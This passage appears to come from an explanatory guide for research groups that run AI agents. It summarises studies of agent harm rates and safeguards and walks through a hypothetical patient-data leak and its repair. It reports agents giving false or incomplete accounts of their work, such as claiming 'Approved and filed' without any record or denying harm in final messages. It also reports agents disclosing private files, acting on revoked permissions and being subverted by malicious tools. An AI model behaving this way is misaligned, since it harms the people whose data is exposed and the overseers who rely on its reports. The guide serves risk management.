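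Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6, caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% of control runs. On 63 of the scenarios, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused it in 12% of runs, while the other five caused it in 15% to 35%. Every scenario contains a known hazard, so these rates don't represent everyday use.

Comparing kinds of scenario is more useful. Every model caused harm more often in scenarios without an attacker (20% to 31%) than in those with untrusted instructions (0% to 28%). Of the 72 reported incidents that did real-world harm, 62 had no attacker. *Agents of Chaos* may therefore make a research group worry too much about deception and too little about ordinary hazards, such as a results folder that contains more than anyone expects. Malicious or altered tools are an exception, with harm in 49% to 73% of runs, so a group should agree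 on which add-ons its agents may install.

Wang and colleagues also tested safeguards on the scenarios where each model had most often caused harm. In one test, a warning after each tool's output named the hazard and its consequence. This reduced harm to 1 of 40 runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% of runs for the other models. With a neutral note of the same length, the harm rate stayed between 83% and 98%. When a simulated user had to confirm actions, no model caused harm, but GPT-5.6 Luna completed only 7 of 27 tasks, compared with 94 of 234 without a safeguard. The simulated user approved only what the task required, and real people are less careful.

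Shekkizhar and colleagues tested agents that served different people or organisations, which is closer to a collaboration between institutions. They identified 20 types of failure in more than 2,500 runs with models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent reported "Approved and filed" when no record of the approval existed. Others pasted whole private files into a conversation when a single fact would have been enough, or submitted the final work before their colleagues' agents had replied. The paper establishes that these failures still occur with newer models, but not how often.

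### Trust between agents

No agent in those runs went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but they accepted the facts behind it. People therefore have to decide when one agent may rely on another.

A good record on one kind of task doesn't justify trust on another. Jarvis protected the stored emails from alteration but disclosed their contents, although both requests came from the same person and concerned the same mailbox. If Tomas's agent has produced 50 correct tables, Mei can reasonably expect the next one to be correct, but she has learnt very little about whether the agent will keep information confidential. Its accuracy also doesn't give it permission to do anything new, because only a person can give that. If Tomas changes the model, even the record on tables becomes much weaker evidence.

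Agreement between two agents is weak evidence that an answer is right when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two agents each get 10 of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is wrong only about 1.2% of the time. But if six of the ten errors come from a weakness they share, an agreed answer is wrong about 6.7% of the time, which is not much better than the 10% for one agent. Agents built on the same model are likely to share weaknesses because they have the same training.

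In *Agents of Chaos*, two agents named Doug and Mira, both using Claude Opus 4.6, received an email claiming that someone had taken over their owner's Discord account. Both correctly rejected it as a trick, but they checked by asking for confirmation on Discord, where an impostor would also have said that nothing was wrong. Each then treated the other's agreement as support. One case can't show that the shared model was to blame, since the agents also had the same owner and relied on the same account.

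Discussion between agents doesn't necessarily help. James Zou, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Science News that groups of agents look for a compromise even when they all know which one is the expert. A second check is more useful if it uses different evidence. To confirm a number in the draft, Mei's agent should open Ruth's original table instead of asking Tomas's agent whether its summary is right.

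### The repair procedure

When something goes wrong, the group should:

1. stop the action, without deleting anything yet
2. withdraw the access that made it possible
3. trace which agents, people and stores received the error
4. tell the people affected
5. correct or delete every copy
6. recheck the results that depend on it
7. change the rule

The order matters because deleting files too early destroys the evidence of where the error spread, and tracing the error is pointless while agents are still copying it.

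Suppose that on day 22, Tomas's agent adds a diagnostic option to the analysis code to investigate a strange average. Ruth's agent runs the new version and returns the results folder as usual, but this time it also contains 31 rows, one for each patient in the average. Nobody had asked for patient-level data, so Ruth's agent saw no request to refuse. Tomas's agent turns the rows into a table by age and posts it in the shared workspace, and Mei's agent adds it to the draft as table 4. The next morning, Mei notices that the line for patients over 90 describes only one person.

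Mei phones Tomas and Ruth, and each of them pauses their own agent. They also stop the agents' scheduled tasks, because an agent that has stopped writing messages may still have a program running. None of them asks an agent to clean up, because of what happened when Ash tried to delete one email.

Ruth removes her agent's permission to send files from the hospital, Tomas blocks his agent's access to the rows, and Mei closes the draft to all three agents. They also check that the systems refuse access, because telling an agent that it has lost access isn't enough. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) describes agents that still treat a permission as valid after someone has withdrawn it.

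The three trace the rows using the records of the file store and the workspace, because an agent's own account may leave out the harm. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful runs. Chugh and colleagues propose that each agent keep a signed record of its conversations that nobody can alter without detection. Without such a record, Ruth and Tomas can compare what her agent sent with what his received.

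| Place | What it holds | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Results folder at the hospital | The 31 rows | The hospital decides whether to keep them |
| Tomas's project folder and its backups | A copy of the rows | Tomas deletes it when the hospital agrees |
| Tomas's agent's private store and conversations | The rows, and perhaps notes about single patients | Tomas deletes them and tests the deletion two days later |
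| The provider of Tomas's agent | Whatever the agent read | The hospital and Tomas's university request deletion |
| Shared workspace | The derived table | Mei deletes the entry and its earlier versions |
| Draft | Table 4 and a sentence based on it | Mei removes both, including from the version history |
| Mei's agent's private store and conversations | The table, and perhaps notes on it | Mei deletes them |
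| The provider of Mei's agent | The table | The hospital and Mei's university request deletion |

Ruth shouldn't wait for this list before she calls the hospital's data-protection officer. Under the GDPR, the hospital generally has 72 hours from learning of a breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to the patients is high, the hospital must tell them too. The hospital judges the risk, so Ruth reports what happened, when, who received the data and what she doesn't yet know. She leaves the rows themselves out of her report.

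The group deletes every copy once the hospital has the evidence it needs. The group keeps a short account of the incident that contains no patient data. If the error had been a wrong number, the group would have corrected every copy instead.

Removing table 4 doesn't undo its influence. Mei rereads the paragraphs her agent edited after the table arrived, and Tomas checks whether he changed any code because of it. He also reruns the main analysis with the code version from before day 22 and compares the numbers. The rows showed which patients returned to hospital, so seeing them could have influenced a choice of method. The authors had approved their analysis plan before anyone ran it, so the main analysis stands. If they change the plan now, the paper must say they did so after seeing individual outcomes.

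When Wang and colleagues restated a rule in the user's message, the models still caused harm in 67% to 80% of runs, so the hospital changes its server instead of giving Ruth's agent a firmer instruction. The server now releases only named summary files, and only if every group in them meets the minimum size. Tomas adds the clause already in Mei's mandate, which requires an agent to leave patient-level data unopened and raise the alarm. Ruth writes a planted case in which new code adds an unexpected file to the results, and the agents get their access back after they pass it.
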